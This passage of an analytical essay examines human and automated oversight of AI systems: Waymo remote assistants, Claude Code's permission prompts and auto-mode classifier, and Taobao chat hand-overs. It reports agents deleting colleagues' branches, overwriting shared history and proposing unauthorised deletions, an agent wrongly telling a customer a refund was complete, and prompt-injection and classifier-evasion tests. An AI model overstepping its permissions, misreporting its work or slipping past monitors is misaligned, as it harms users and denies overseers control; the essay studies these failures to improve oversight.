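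Now suppose that driving past an active bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting for no reason. If q is the chance that the signals are active after a "No", the car should move only when

1,000 × q < 1 − q

which means q must be below about 0.1%. The actual figure of 8% is more than 80 times too high, even though the assistants in the example are almost always right. If the signals were active in only half of such stops, a "No" would still be wrong 1% of the time.

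A second "No" from another assistant would lower the figure to about 0.09%, just inside the limit. That calculation assumes the two assistants make mistakes independently, but two people looking at the same dim video might well make the same mistake.

Waymo's software can also reject an assistant's advice, which is in principle a further safeguard. McNamara points to a video in which an assistant suggests a route and the car delays taking it because a cyclist is about to cross. The safeguard works there because the car has better information about the cyclist than the assistant does. In Austin, the software had referred the question at issue to a person, so it may have had little basis for overruling the reply. A check for obstacles would not necessarily have helped either, because the lane past the bus could be clear but still illegal to use.

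Neither Waymo nor the NTSB has published an alternative design, so the changes suggested here are analysis, not findings. The software could ask what the bus's lights and stop arms are doing and offer the answers "active", "off", "not a school bus" and "can't tell". The car could need more evidence to move than to stay. One "active" answer would hold it, but it would move only after two assistants had separately answered "off" or "not a school bus", or after its own cameras had detected the stop arms folding away. The assistant's screen could also play the previous ten seconds automatically, so that the assistant would see them without having to rewind.

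With these changes, a car might wait for a while behind an empty parked bus with its lights off, blocking traffic and annoying its passenger. Assistants would also spend more time on each school bus. But the answers take seconds, and school buses are a small part of what a taxi encounters in a day, so the added delay and work seem small for this type of question. They would be much greater if Waymo required two answers about every traffic cone.

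Whether to show the assistant the software's assessment is harder to decide. A message that the software had classified the signals as active might have made this assistant look again. But when the software is wrong, automation bias could lead the assistant to agree with it. One way to avoid this is commit-first review, in which the assistant answers before seeing the software's assessment.

### The assurance that cars ignore bad advice

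Markey's office published its findings in March 2026 as *Remote Back Seat Operators*. All seven companies had assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from a remote worker. The report concludes that the Austin incident casts doubt on this assurance.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, made a much stronger claim than Waymo. It wrote that its vehicle "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality", but a vehicle that could always detect such conflicts would seldom need guidance. Waymo wrote that its system "can also reject" suggestions and is designed to refuse unsafe paths. The Austin incident doesn't contradict the literal wording of either Waymo statement, but it shows that the ability to reject advice is a weak protection when the advice is a false statement of fact.

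Senator Markey's office asked whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. The office's general concern about licences is with the Philippine centres, where assistants need only a local one, but this assistant was in Michigan. A slow connection also seems an unlikely explanation, because a 150-millisecond delay is far too short to hide stop arms that were out while several cars went past. A much longer connection fault could have hidden them, and the NTSB has not ruled one out.

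Senator Markey's office has announced legislation on where remote assistants work, how much connection delay is allowed, what qualifications assistants need and what companies must report. Limits on location and delay would probably have made no difference on East Oltorf Street. Reporting rules could help more, because none of the seven companies would disclose how often its vehicles request help. Without that figure and the share of answers that are wrong, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether errors like the one in Austin are rare or common.

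In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance programme and confirmed that its training and daily operations followed an industry guide to best practice. The audit also checked that assistants were giving advice and not driving remotely. A programme can pass both checks even if the questions put to its assistants are badly designed.

Waymo responded to the NTSB's account by promising to cooperate. According to School Bus Fleet, it was also running tests with the school district to better understand the lighting patterns on stop arms. Neither step explains why the assistant said "No" or why the car acted on it. In a letter to Markey written before the senator's report, Waymo had stressed that assistants advise the car and do not control it, according to the Axios article *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. That distinction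 is not very reassuring here, because the car stayed where it was until the advice arrived and then left.

Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, also argued when the NTSB opened its investigation that the company's cars behave better around school buses than people do (Claims Journal, *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, 2026). Human drivers committed the vast majority of the thousands of illegal passes the Austin school district has recorded in the school year, but they also drive the vast majority of the cars, so the totals don't show who is safer. Koopman roughly estimates in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo's record on this offence is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers.

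### The software fault is a separate problem

Waymo cars had been passing school buses in Austin for months before January, and a different failure explains many of those cases. Waymo described it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software includes features that keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An August 2025 update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the car out of its way.

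Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025 and filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. The school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could show that the fault was fixed, and Shepardson reports that Waymo refused.

According to the recall, the software decided to pass the bus without involving a remote assistant. On 12 January, about eight weeks after the correction, the car stopped and moved only after an assistant had answered its request for help. Correcting how the software reasons about blocked buses would not prevent an assistant from giving a wrong answer. Better training for assistants would not have prevented the failures described in the recall either, because those cars did not request help. But how the software uses an answer is part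 of its design, so the January incident cannot be attributed to the assistant alone.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the correction had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator identified came after Waymo said the correction was complete. That count may overstate the correction's failures, because it could include cases like the one on East Oltorf Street, in which the software had stopped the car and a person's answer released it. NHTSA intends to determine what caused the later incidents, which should show how many involved an assistant.

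Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). This is encouraging, but schools were closed for the summer during part of that period, and a violation can lead to a citation only if someone detects it. Austin's buses carry cameras to record violations, while Koopman notes that the reports from Atlanta depend on people who happen to be watching.

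The NTSB has since added another Austin incident, from 25 March, to its investigation, as Talk1370 reported in *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. It has not announced a probable cause for any of the incidents. Koopman expects a final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened, so early 2027 at the soonest. The report's recommendations will not bind Waymo or the regulator, but it may show what was on the assistant's screen.

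## Permission prompts in Claude Code

Programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, are present from the start, unlike the Waymo assistant, who had to answer one question about a street they had not been watching. But until August 2026, the agent by default asked programmers for approval before nearly every change it made. Anthropic has since given most of these decisions to a second AI model. To justify this, the company cites an experiment in which people approved about six of every seven dangerous commands.

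### What the programmer sees

Suppose a programmer tells Claude Code to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. Claude picks several and prepares a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) to delete them. In Manual mode, as Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation calls it, Claude Code stops and shows the command in a permission prompt. The programmer can approve it, approve it and turn off similar prompts, or refuse. Most file edits and network requests also bring up a prompt, but reading the project's files does not.

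To judge the deletion, the programmer needs to know whether the branches exist only on their own machine or also on the server their colleagues use, and whether anyone still needs them. The command may not show either. In one incident in Anthropic's internal log, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches on a shared server.

Each prompt takes seconds to answer, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) estimates that developers answer dozens or hundreds a day. Many users get rid of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Five percent allowed every command, and another 43% had rules such as allowing any Python program, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send data. A quarter of interactive sessions started in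 a mode that skips almost all checks, so nobody was approving individual commands in them.

### A classifier in place of the person

Auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks an action before it runs. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that only read information skip the classifier. Edits to files inside the project also skip it, because the programmer can review and undo them through version control. The classifier checks all other actions, including shell commands and network requests, unless the user has written a narrow rule that covers them.

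The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that Claude cannot influence the classifier toward a bad decision. It leaves out the results because a file or web page could contain planted instructions. However, if a user says "cancel my job" and Claude tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier cannot determine whether Claude looked up the ID or invented it.

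The check has a fast first stage that gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking, and a second stage that reasons at length about anything the first one flagged. In Anthropic's tests in March 2026, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. Adding the second stage cut that to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

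In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, a user had asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and looks for another way to do the task. Claude Code also notifies the programmer, who can approve the action from a list of recent blocks. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the programmer approves the prompted action.

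In Manual mode, the kind of action determines whether Claude Code asks a person, while in auto mode it stops work and asks only after repeated blocks. The limits on blocks protect against an agent that keeps trying to do something the classifier recognises as dangerous, but not against a dangerous action that the classifier allows, because allowed actions do not count towards either limit.

### From research preview to default

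Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March as a research preview for Team plan customers, and recommended using it in isolated environments. On 10 July Anthropic made it available to all Claude Code users. On 7 August it announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported the change on the day it took effect.

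The default soon spread further. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), in an edition checked against the software on 12 November, lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Manual mode is still the default for automated runs and for organisations using a configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law.

On 22 October Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The company had tested auto mode in Claude Code and used the findings to strengthen it across its products, but it published data only on Claude Code. A programmer can usually restore an edited file from the project's history, so the data may be a poor guide to other work, where a mistake may be impossible to undo, as when a customer has already read an email.

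### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

For the experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was of interest. They worked in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. Anthropic also checked whether auto mode would block the same commands.

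The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
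| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the classifier would have stopped 943 of the commands (89.6%), only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone.

The people also caught a smaller share of the commands that the classifier missed (5%) than of those it blocked (15%). If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of 6, and chance would rarely produce so large a shortfall. Some commands seem to have been hard for both to recognise.

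People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in the session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop in people's rate directly measures approval fatigue, although part of it may have another cause. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it did not, the testers who got through 50 prompts before seeing it may have been those who clicked fastest and read least from the beginning.

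Fatigue within the session also cannot explain most of the misses. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even when they had answered few prompts. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their ordinary work, failed to understand the commands, or assumed that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. A rest break might bring a tired reviewer back to catching 17% of dangerous commands, which would still be far too few to rely on.

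The last explanation is a serious weakness of the experiment. A programmer looking at a command that would erase their own unfinished work has a reason to read it that the testers lacked. The programmer also knows the project, so is more likely to notice a wrong folder name. The dangerous commands may have favoured the classifier too, since Anthropic describes them as clear cases and the classifier's built-in rules list many kinds of clearly dangerous action. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, shortly before making it the default.

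Still, people working on their own projects would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier's 89%. The experiment is good evidence that people who answer a long stream of prompts are a weak safeguard against obvious dangers, but it is less informative about how much worse they are than the classifier in real work.

Comparing catch rates alone is also unfair, because a classifier that blocked everything would catch 100%. Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the testers refused, or how many the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. The 0.4% rate from March suggests that the classifier seldom obstructs ordinary work, but that test involved an earlier version and Anthropic's own staff.

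### What a 97% approval rate can show

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. Anthropic sees such a high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, but acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe and routine.

The approval rate alone can't show how carefully a programmer reviews commands. Suppose Claude proposes 1,000 commands, of which 10 are dangerous and another 20 are harmless but unwanted, perhaps because they would run the wrong test. A programmer who reads every command carefully refuses those 30 and approves 97%. A programmer who refuses 30 commands at random, without reading them, also approves 97%, but on average stops only 0.3 of the 10 dangerous ones.

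If a new model proposed fewer unwanted commands, an attentive programmer would approve a larger share of its commands. The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% could reflect a better model, growing inattention, or a change in who uses the product.

Telling careful reviewers from careless ones requires knowing which commands a reviewer should have refused. The experiment planted a dangerous command in each session, so its results are much stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate. A company could plant test cases in its own review queue for the same purpose.

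### Approving a plan instead of a command

In Claude Code's plan mode, Claude proposes changes before editing anything. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic cites this difference as evidence that people scrutinise some kinds of question more closely than others.

This is plausible because a plan arrives once, at a natural pause, and describes the work in words. The programmer knows what they want the software to do and can object to an approach without decoding a shell command. They also have more to gain by objecting, since correcting a plan can prevent an hour of work in the wrong direction.

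But rejecting a plan is less final than refusing a command. According to the documentation, someone who doesn't accept a plan chooses "No, keep planning" and tells Claude what to change, so many of the 39% may be requests for small revisions, such as a different file name.

A plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command. Suppose a plan involves 16 choices and a programmer has a 3% chance of objecting to each, independently of the others. The chance that they accept all 16 is 0.97^16, or about 61%, so they would reject 39% of plans even if they read each choice no more closely than a command. Real objections are not independent and plans vary in length, but the example shows that the 13-fold difference in rejection rates need not come from closer reading.

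A higher rejection rate doesn't prove better judgement either, since some rejected plans were probably fine and some accepted ones were probably bad. Anthropic could test this by planting a serious flaw in a plan and measuring how often people notice it, as it did with commands. It has reported no such test, so it is unknown whether people judge plans better than commands.

The figures suggest that how much work one question covers deserves as much thought as what triggers it. Claude's own questions tend to cover more work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) grouped the reasons Claude stopped of its own accord. The most common, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, while asking for approval before an action accounted for 11%. Users can contribute to a choice between approaches because it depends on what they want.

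Reviewing a plan cannot replace checking individual actions. A programmer may read a plan closely and sensibly approve the step "Remove the outdated branches", but the agent may still carry it out by deleting a colleague's work. The person seems better suited to settling the plan and the classifier to checking the commands, though Anthropic's data do not test this division of labour directly.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

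Anthropic also compared the two arrangements in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A language model then scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. On the 0-to-10 severity scale, overwriting a scratch file was a 0, deleting rows from a company's live database was a 7, and leaking a company's entire source code was a 10.

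Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic checked.

These sessions are more realistic than the experiment, but during May and June users chose whether to use auto mode rather than being assigned to it at random. Anthropic had told users in March that auto mode was no substitute for careful review on high-stakes infrastructure. Anyone who followed that advice did their riskiest work, where a mistake was more likely to reach a live database, under manual approval. Manual sessions could therefore contain more serious harm even if users reviewed the actions well.

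The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not say what share of all sessions it flagged in each mode. Suppose its systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer and have more chances to trigger an alert. Serious unrequested harm would then have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, reversing the result. Without the real flagging rates, which may be very different, the comparison cannot show that auto mode makes serious harm less likely.

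### Dangers that depend on unstated limits

Outside tests of the classifier have had mixed results, which depend largely on whether the danger is visible in the command. Anthropic commissioned two of the more favourable tests. In one, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, supplied synthetic attacks, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it against them. In the other, Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attempts on average succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop.

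In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) agrees that constant requests to click "OK" will not keep people safe, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He describes an attack in which the instructions for testing software tell the agent to fetch files with a tool that steals data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it. A person reading the prompt might also miss it, since the command would look like routine preparation.

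Independent researchers have concentrated on vague requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code requests such as to cancel "the stale jobs" on a computer cluster where some jobs belonged to other people. An early version of auto mode let most of the unauthorised actions through. Many never reached the classifier because they were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their results with Anthropic's figures for ordinary work, since they designed the requests to be ambiguous.

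In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested newer versions of Claude Code and two rival products on the same set of tasks. The three automatic checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change. Claude Code's checker had the lowest approval rate, but it blocked 46% of the forbidden actions and 37% of the permitted ones, so it barely distinguished between the two.

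The main reason was missing information. Of the 143 forbidden actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. A user might ask an agent to delete old experiment files without saying that it may delete only the user's own. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating whose files, which environment and which part of the software the request covered, the checkers missed only 8% to 26% of the same actions and wrongly blocked fewer permitted ones. When the agents restarted the tasks with that sentence included, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

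The added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, which users' own instructions often won't be. Yang and colleagues also did not test human reviewers, who may approve such actions just as readily when a prompt shows only a job number. But the results help explain how a classifier that blocks 89% of obviously dangerous commands can fail on an ordinary deletion. The deletion is wrong because of who owns the target, and the classifier was never given that information.

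The programmer often has that fact and could supply it in a few words if asked at the start. Answering "Should I delete only your files?" is a much better use of their attention than approving each deletion. Auto mode encourages Claude to keep going without stopping to clarify, so a programmer who starts a vague task in that mode has more reason to write the limits into the first message.

### The reviewing that remains

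Even before the default changed, people relied less on prompts as they gained experience. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of them, compared with over 40% for users who had reached 750. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

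Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but people may interrupt more without paying closer attention, because once they turn prompts off, interrupting is the only way to object. Interruptions were also often unrelated to danger. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

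The experienced users in this study chose automatic approval after working with the agent for some time. Since August, new users have had a similar arrangement from their first day, though a classifier checks some of the actions. They may miss a chance to learn what Claude's usual commands look like, which would make it harder to know when to interrupt. But people who approve 97% of prompts by reflex may not learn much either.

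Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions that involve high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. This can be reasonable when a mistake would do enough damage, even though people added only 0.6 points to the catch rate in the experiment. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a prompt takes five seconds to answer. If reviewers did only as well as the testers, a person backing up the classifier would stop one extra dangerous command for roughly every 175,000 prompts, which would take about 240 hours to answer. A company might gladly accept that much work to avoid losing its customer database, but not to save a scratch file.

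Reviewers should also do better than that if they see few prompts and each one concerns a system they know and are responsible for. Some programmers already work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches off auto mode and checks each tool call by hand when Claude is working on live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but reads Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at the health company Garner Health has set up auto mode so that it doesn't approve messages to other people.

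The seller chose these satisfied customers, and they do not report how many errors the remaining reviews catch. Anthropic's experiment did not measure this either, because its testers answered a stream of prompts about a project that was not their own. Anthropic asks people to keep reviewing the few commands that could damage their own company's systems, but how well they do so is still untested.

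## Customer service chats handed over at Alibaba

Unlike a programmer, who can refuse a command in Claude Code before it runs, a customer service worker who takes over a chat from an AI agent arrives after the agent has spoken to the customer, and sometimes after it has annoyed them. In August 2024 Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, ran a randomized experiment on such hand-overs at its shopping site Taobao, and researchers published the results in May 2026. Workers coped well when the agent couldn't handle a question. Chats in which the customer had become frustrated went badly, though it is hard to tell how much the hand-over contributed.

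### Three routes to a person

Taobao's online customer service has 38,000 gig workers, according to *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, a Tuck School of Business article about an experiment at Taobao. One of the researchers, Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, teaches at Tuck. The 17-day experiment randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise an AI agent while also handling chats of their own. Another 345 handled every chat themselves. The researchers analysed 680,676 chats, including some from the two weeks before the experiment began.

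A language model first sorted incoming chats by whether the agent could attempt them, and only 5.8% were eligible. Workers typically had about three chats open at once, which for treated workers could include chats the agent was conducting.

The agent used the customer's order and earlier chats to identify the problem, asked questions, and then followed a standard procedure that specified what to do and say. Two programs monitored the chat. One triggered a technical escalation when the request had moved beyond what the agent could do, and the other triggered an emotional escalation when it detected frustration or doubts about the service. A worker watching the chat could also take over without waiting for either program. Whoever took over had to finish the chat.

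The agent was a 2024 system, and people finished 65% of the chats it started. That share is a poor guide to today's agents, because a current model would probably need less help with technical questions. How hard it is to take over a chat with a frustrated customer depends less on the model. Alibaba's products still include hand-overs. Alibaba Cloud's *Transferring a call to a human agent* describes a feature that a rule, a customer's request or a language model can trigger. Once a person has taken over, the conversation cannot go back to the AI agent.

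### Results by route

The researchers measured how long each chat lasted, whether the customer came back about the same issue within seven days, and how the customer rated the service from 1 to 5. They paired each of the agent's chats with one that a worker in the control group had handled from start to finish. The two chats in each pair were similar in the type of problem, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, and the worker's past performance. The table shows how the agent's chats differed from the human-only chats they were paired with.

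| What happened to the chat | Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 4,879 | +19.1% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 954 | +40.8% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Worker-initiated takeover | 1,362 | +9.5% | −3.2 points (uncertain) | −0.524 |
| No escalation | 3,874 | −64.6% | no clear change | −0.858 |

The percentages for duration come from a statistical model of the logarithm of duration, so they are approximations that work well only for small changes. With an exact conversion, emotional escalations are about 50% longer and chats without escalation are about 48% shorter. The order of the four groups stays the same.

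Technical escalations worked well. These chats were longer than their matches, but customers rated them just as highly and were no more likely to come back. This is despite the agent having failed at them, which means they may well have been harder. The estimates are fairly precise, with a margin of error of about 0.17 rating points and 2 percentage points for repeat contacts.

After worker-initiated takeovers, ratings fell, but customers seemed somewhat less likely to return with the same problem, although that improvement could be due to chance. Ratings fell less than after emotional escalations, but this difference could also be due to chance because few customers leave a rating. There were 418 ratings in the comparison for worker-initiated takeovers and 446 in the one for emotional escalations, counting both the agent's chats and their matches. The difference in repeat contacts between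 the two types of handover, about 9 points, is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The chats with no escalation show what customers thought of the agent when nobody stepped in. Their ratings fell almost as much as those of emotional escalations. Repeat contacts hardly changed in these chats, so the researchers suspect that customers disliked the agent's way of communicating. A low rating after an emotional escalation may therefore partly reflect the customer's experience of the agent, and is not by itself evidence that the worker handled the chat badly. The rise in repeat contacts after emotional escalations is a better sign that something went wrong with the solution.

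Across all eligible chats, ratings fell by 0.412 points. Weighting each group's change by its number of chats suggests that about two-thirds of the fall came from chats that nobody took over, and less than a fifth from emotional escalations. Handling emotional escalations better would therefore help, but most of the fall in ratings would remain.

It is also uncertain whether the agent solved problems as well as people did. In the main analysis, repeat contacts in eligible chats rose by 2.3 points, which could have been due to chance. With the data grouped by hour instead of by day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant. Alibaba has since put more weight on whether agents resolve the problem. Its global trade site, Alibaba.com, described in Fortune (2026) a test of 107 commerce tasks, some in after-sales service, that grades agents on whether they finish the job as well as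 on what they write.

### Taking over a damaged chat

In one transcript from the study, a customer had paid 653 for a product but received a refund of only 598. The AI agent apologised, received a screenshot of the refund and, following its procedure, said that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. A worker then took over. The customer asked where the money was, and the worker had to confirm the order number before finding that the refund request had left out a service fee. The worker refunded the rest, and the customer thanked them.

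The worker in this example had to catch up on the facts and correct a wrong answer. A good escalation packet could have helped with the first task by listing the order number, the two amounts and what the agent had already told the customer, but the customer would still have received the wrong answer.

The customer in this transcript was only mildly annoyed. The researchers think that in emotional escalations, workers often decide the chat can't be saved and so try less. They call this learned helplessness, a psychology term for becoming passive after learning that one's actions make no difference. Tuck School of Business quotes Lu as saying that rescue "may not be effective at all" when customers have strong negative feelings.

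After taking over an emotional escalation, workers sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after a technical one. A language model also rated the workers' side of each transcript, and its ratings agreed with those of human raters in 92% to 95% of the chats checked. According to the model's ratings, workers took the initiative, for example by explaining something or following up unprompted, in 44% of emotional escalations and 57% of technical ones. In emotional escalations they also asked fewer useful questions and offered less specific solutions, but showed about as much empathy as in other chats.

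Some of these differences are small, and one is misleading. Workers took an average of 21 seconds to reply after an emotional escalation and 20 seconds after a technical one, a gap that could be due to chance. The misleading difference is in the worker's share of the conversation, which the researchers cite as 43% after emotional escalations and 65% after technical ones. Workers had almost the same number of exchanges with customers in both cases, 5.1 and 5.5. Their share was lower after emotional escalations mainly because the agent had talked for longer before the hand-over, for roughly seven exchanges compared with three, judging from the averages.

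The drop in initiative is the strongest evidence of reduced effort, but it has other possible explanations. Workers may have had little left to ask a customer who had already answered seven rounds of questions. Some customers may have stopped replying, or wanted something that company policy did not allow, which would leave the worker with no specific solution to offer. The researchers inferred the workers' state of mind from transcripts and did not report asking them.

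Workers also had few chances to learn helplessness from the agent's failures. The treated group received 972 emotional escalations before matching, or about three per worker over the 17 days. If workers expected to fail, they more likely learned this from angry customers in their ordinary work or during the agent's first months at Taobao, which had used it since May.

Earlier research suggests that anger alone does not make workers write less. *Do Customer Emotions Affect Agent Speed?* (Altman, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2021) studied an online contact centre and compared messages within the same request, to separate the effect of a customer's emotion from that of a difficult case. When customers expressed negative emotion, workers replied more slowly but wrote longer messages, and the request took more messages to complete, whereas Alibaba's workers sent fewer messages. This gives some support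 to the idea that inheriting an angry customer differs from having one become angry during a chat the worker has handled from the start. But the two studies measured effort differently, and the Alibaba study compared workers with colleagues handling technical escalations, not with their own calmer moments in the same chat.

Altman and colleagues also found the reverse effect, in which slow replies and long exchanges made customers more negative. A worker who hesitates over a chat that looks hopeless could therefore make it worse. A long exchange with the agent could also have caused some of the anger that the monitoring program eventually detected.

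### Late hand-over or a harder customer?

The experiment randomly assigned which workers supervised the agent, which makes its overall comparisons trustworthy. The fall of 0.412 in ratings for eligible chats can reasonably be attributed to introducing the agent with its human supervisors. But whether a chat became a technical or an emotional escalation depended on how the conversation went, not on random assignment, and the researchers could match chats only on what they knew at the start.

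Suppose, for example, that one customer in ten wants a refund that the rules forbid, gets angry no matter who answers, and gives a rating of 1. Everyone else gives a 4. If the monitoring program flags exactly these angry customers' chats, the flagged chats will average 1. The human-only chats matched to them look the same at the start, but only one in ten involves a forbidden refund, so they average 3.7. The flagged chats would score 2.7 points lower even if neither the agent nor the hand-over had done any harm.

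Workers may also have chosen to take over chats where they thought they could help, and left hopeless ones to the agent until an alarm forced them to step in. The better record on repeat contacts after worker-initiated takeovers could then reflect which chats workers chose as well as when they stepped in.

Emotional escalations also tended to come late in a chat, while technical escalations and worker-initiated takeovers came much earlier. The researchers conclude that early intervention matters most, and point out that workers put in similar effort after technical escalations and after their own takeovers. This is plausible, but customers handed over late were more often angry, so the data cannot show whether workers would have done better with the same customers five exchanges earlier.

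Other evidence on timing is suggestive but indirect. QUT's *Chatbots cost-effective but can create customer fury* describes a study by Paula Dootson and Yu-Shan Huang of customers whom a chatbot had failed. Telling customers only late in the chat, after the failure, that a human employee was available made them more likely to become aggressive. But among customers who felt they were participating heavily in the service, telling them early led to more aggression. Dootson suggests these customers may have felt that the company had staff available but didn't value its customers enough to start them with a person. The study, which had 145 participants according to AdNews, was about when customers heard about human help, not when a person took over. It supports telling most customers early that they can reach a person, but it doesn't show that earlier is always better.

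Alibaba could separate the effect of a handover's timing from the effect of its type by randomly varying the sensitivity of the program that detects frustration. In half of the agent's chats, the program would bring in a worker at the first sign of irritation, and in the other half it would wait as it does now. Comparing all the chats in each half, including those that never reached a worker, would avoid comparing customers who became angry with customers who might not have. It would also show how much worker time the earlier handovers take.

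That drawback could be considerable, because a more sensitive alarm would interrupt some chats that the agent would have finished in about half the time a person takes. Some of the interrupted customers might be pleased, though, because customers gave poor ratings to chats that stayed with the agent. The cost rule for escalating includes the reviewer's chance of success. If the researchers are right about timing, that chance falls while the agent keeps trying, and an agent that waits too long may hand over a case the reviewer can no longer fix.

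### Specialist supervisors or mixed roles

Introducing the agent also affected chats it did not handle. When treated workers handled chats that were ineligible for the agent, ratings were 0.091 points higher than they would otherwise have been, and chats were about 1.8% shorter. Repeat contacts did not change. These results compare randomly assigned workers, so they avoid the selection problem that affects the results for the escalation types.

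The average gain on ineligible chats was only 0.091, but these chats made up 94.2% of the total. They therefore outweigh the average loss of 0.412 on eligible chats, leaving a net gain of about 0.06 per chat. The researchers' direct estimate for all chats was 0.055, which is too uncertain to rule out no effect. A company that looked only at the overall figure would miss the substantial loss for a small group of customers.

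The researchers attribute the gain to attention. While handling an ineligible chat, treated workers switched to other chats less often and spent six seconds less away from it. The change is slight, since workers in the whole sample spent an average of 213 seconds away from each chat. Presumably a chat that the agent was conducting needed less of their attention than one they had to answer themselves. If so, the improvement may have a drawback, since a worker concentrating on their own customer may not notice when the agent's customer starts to lose patience.

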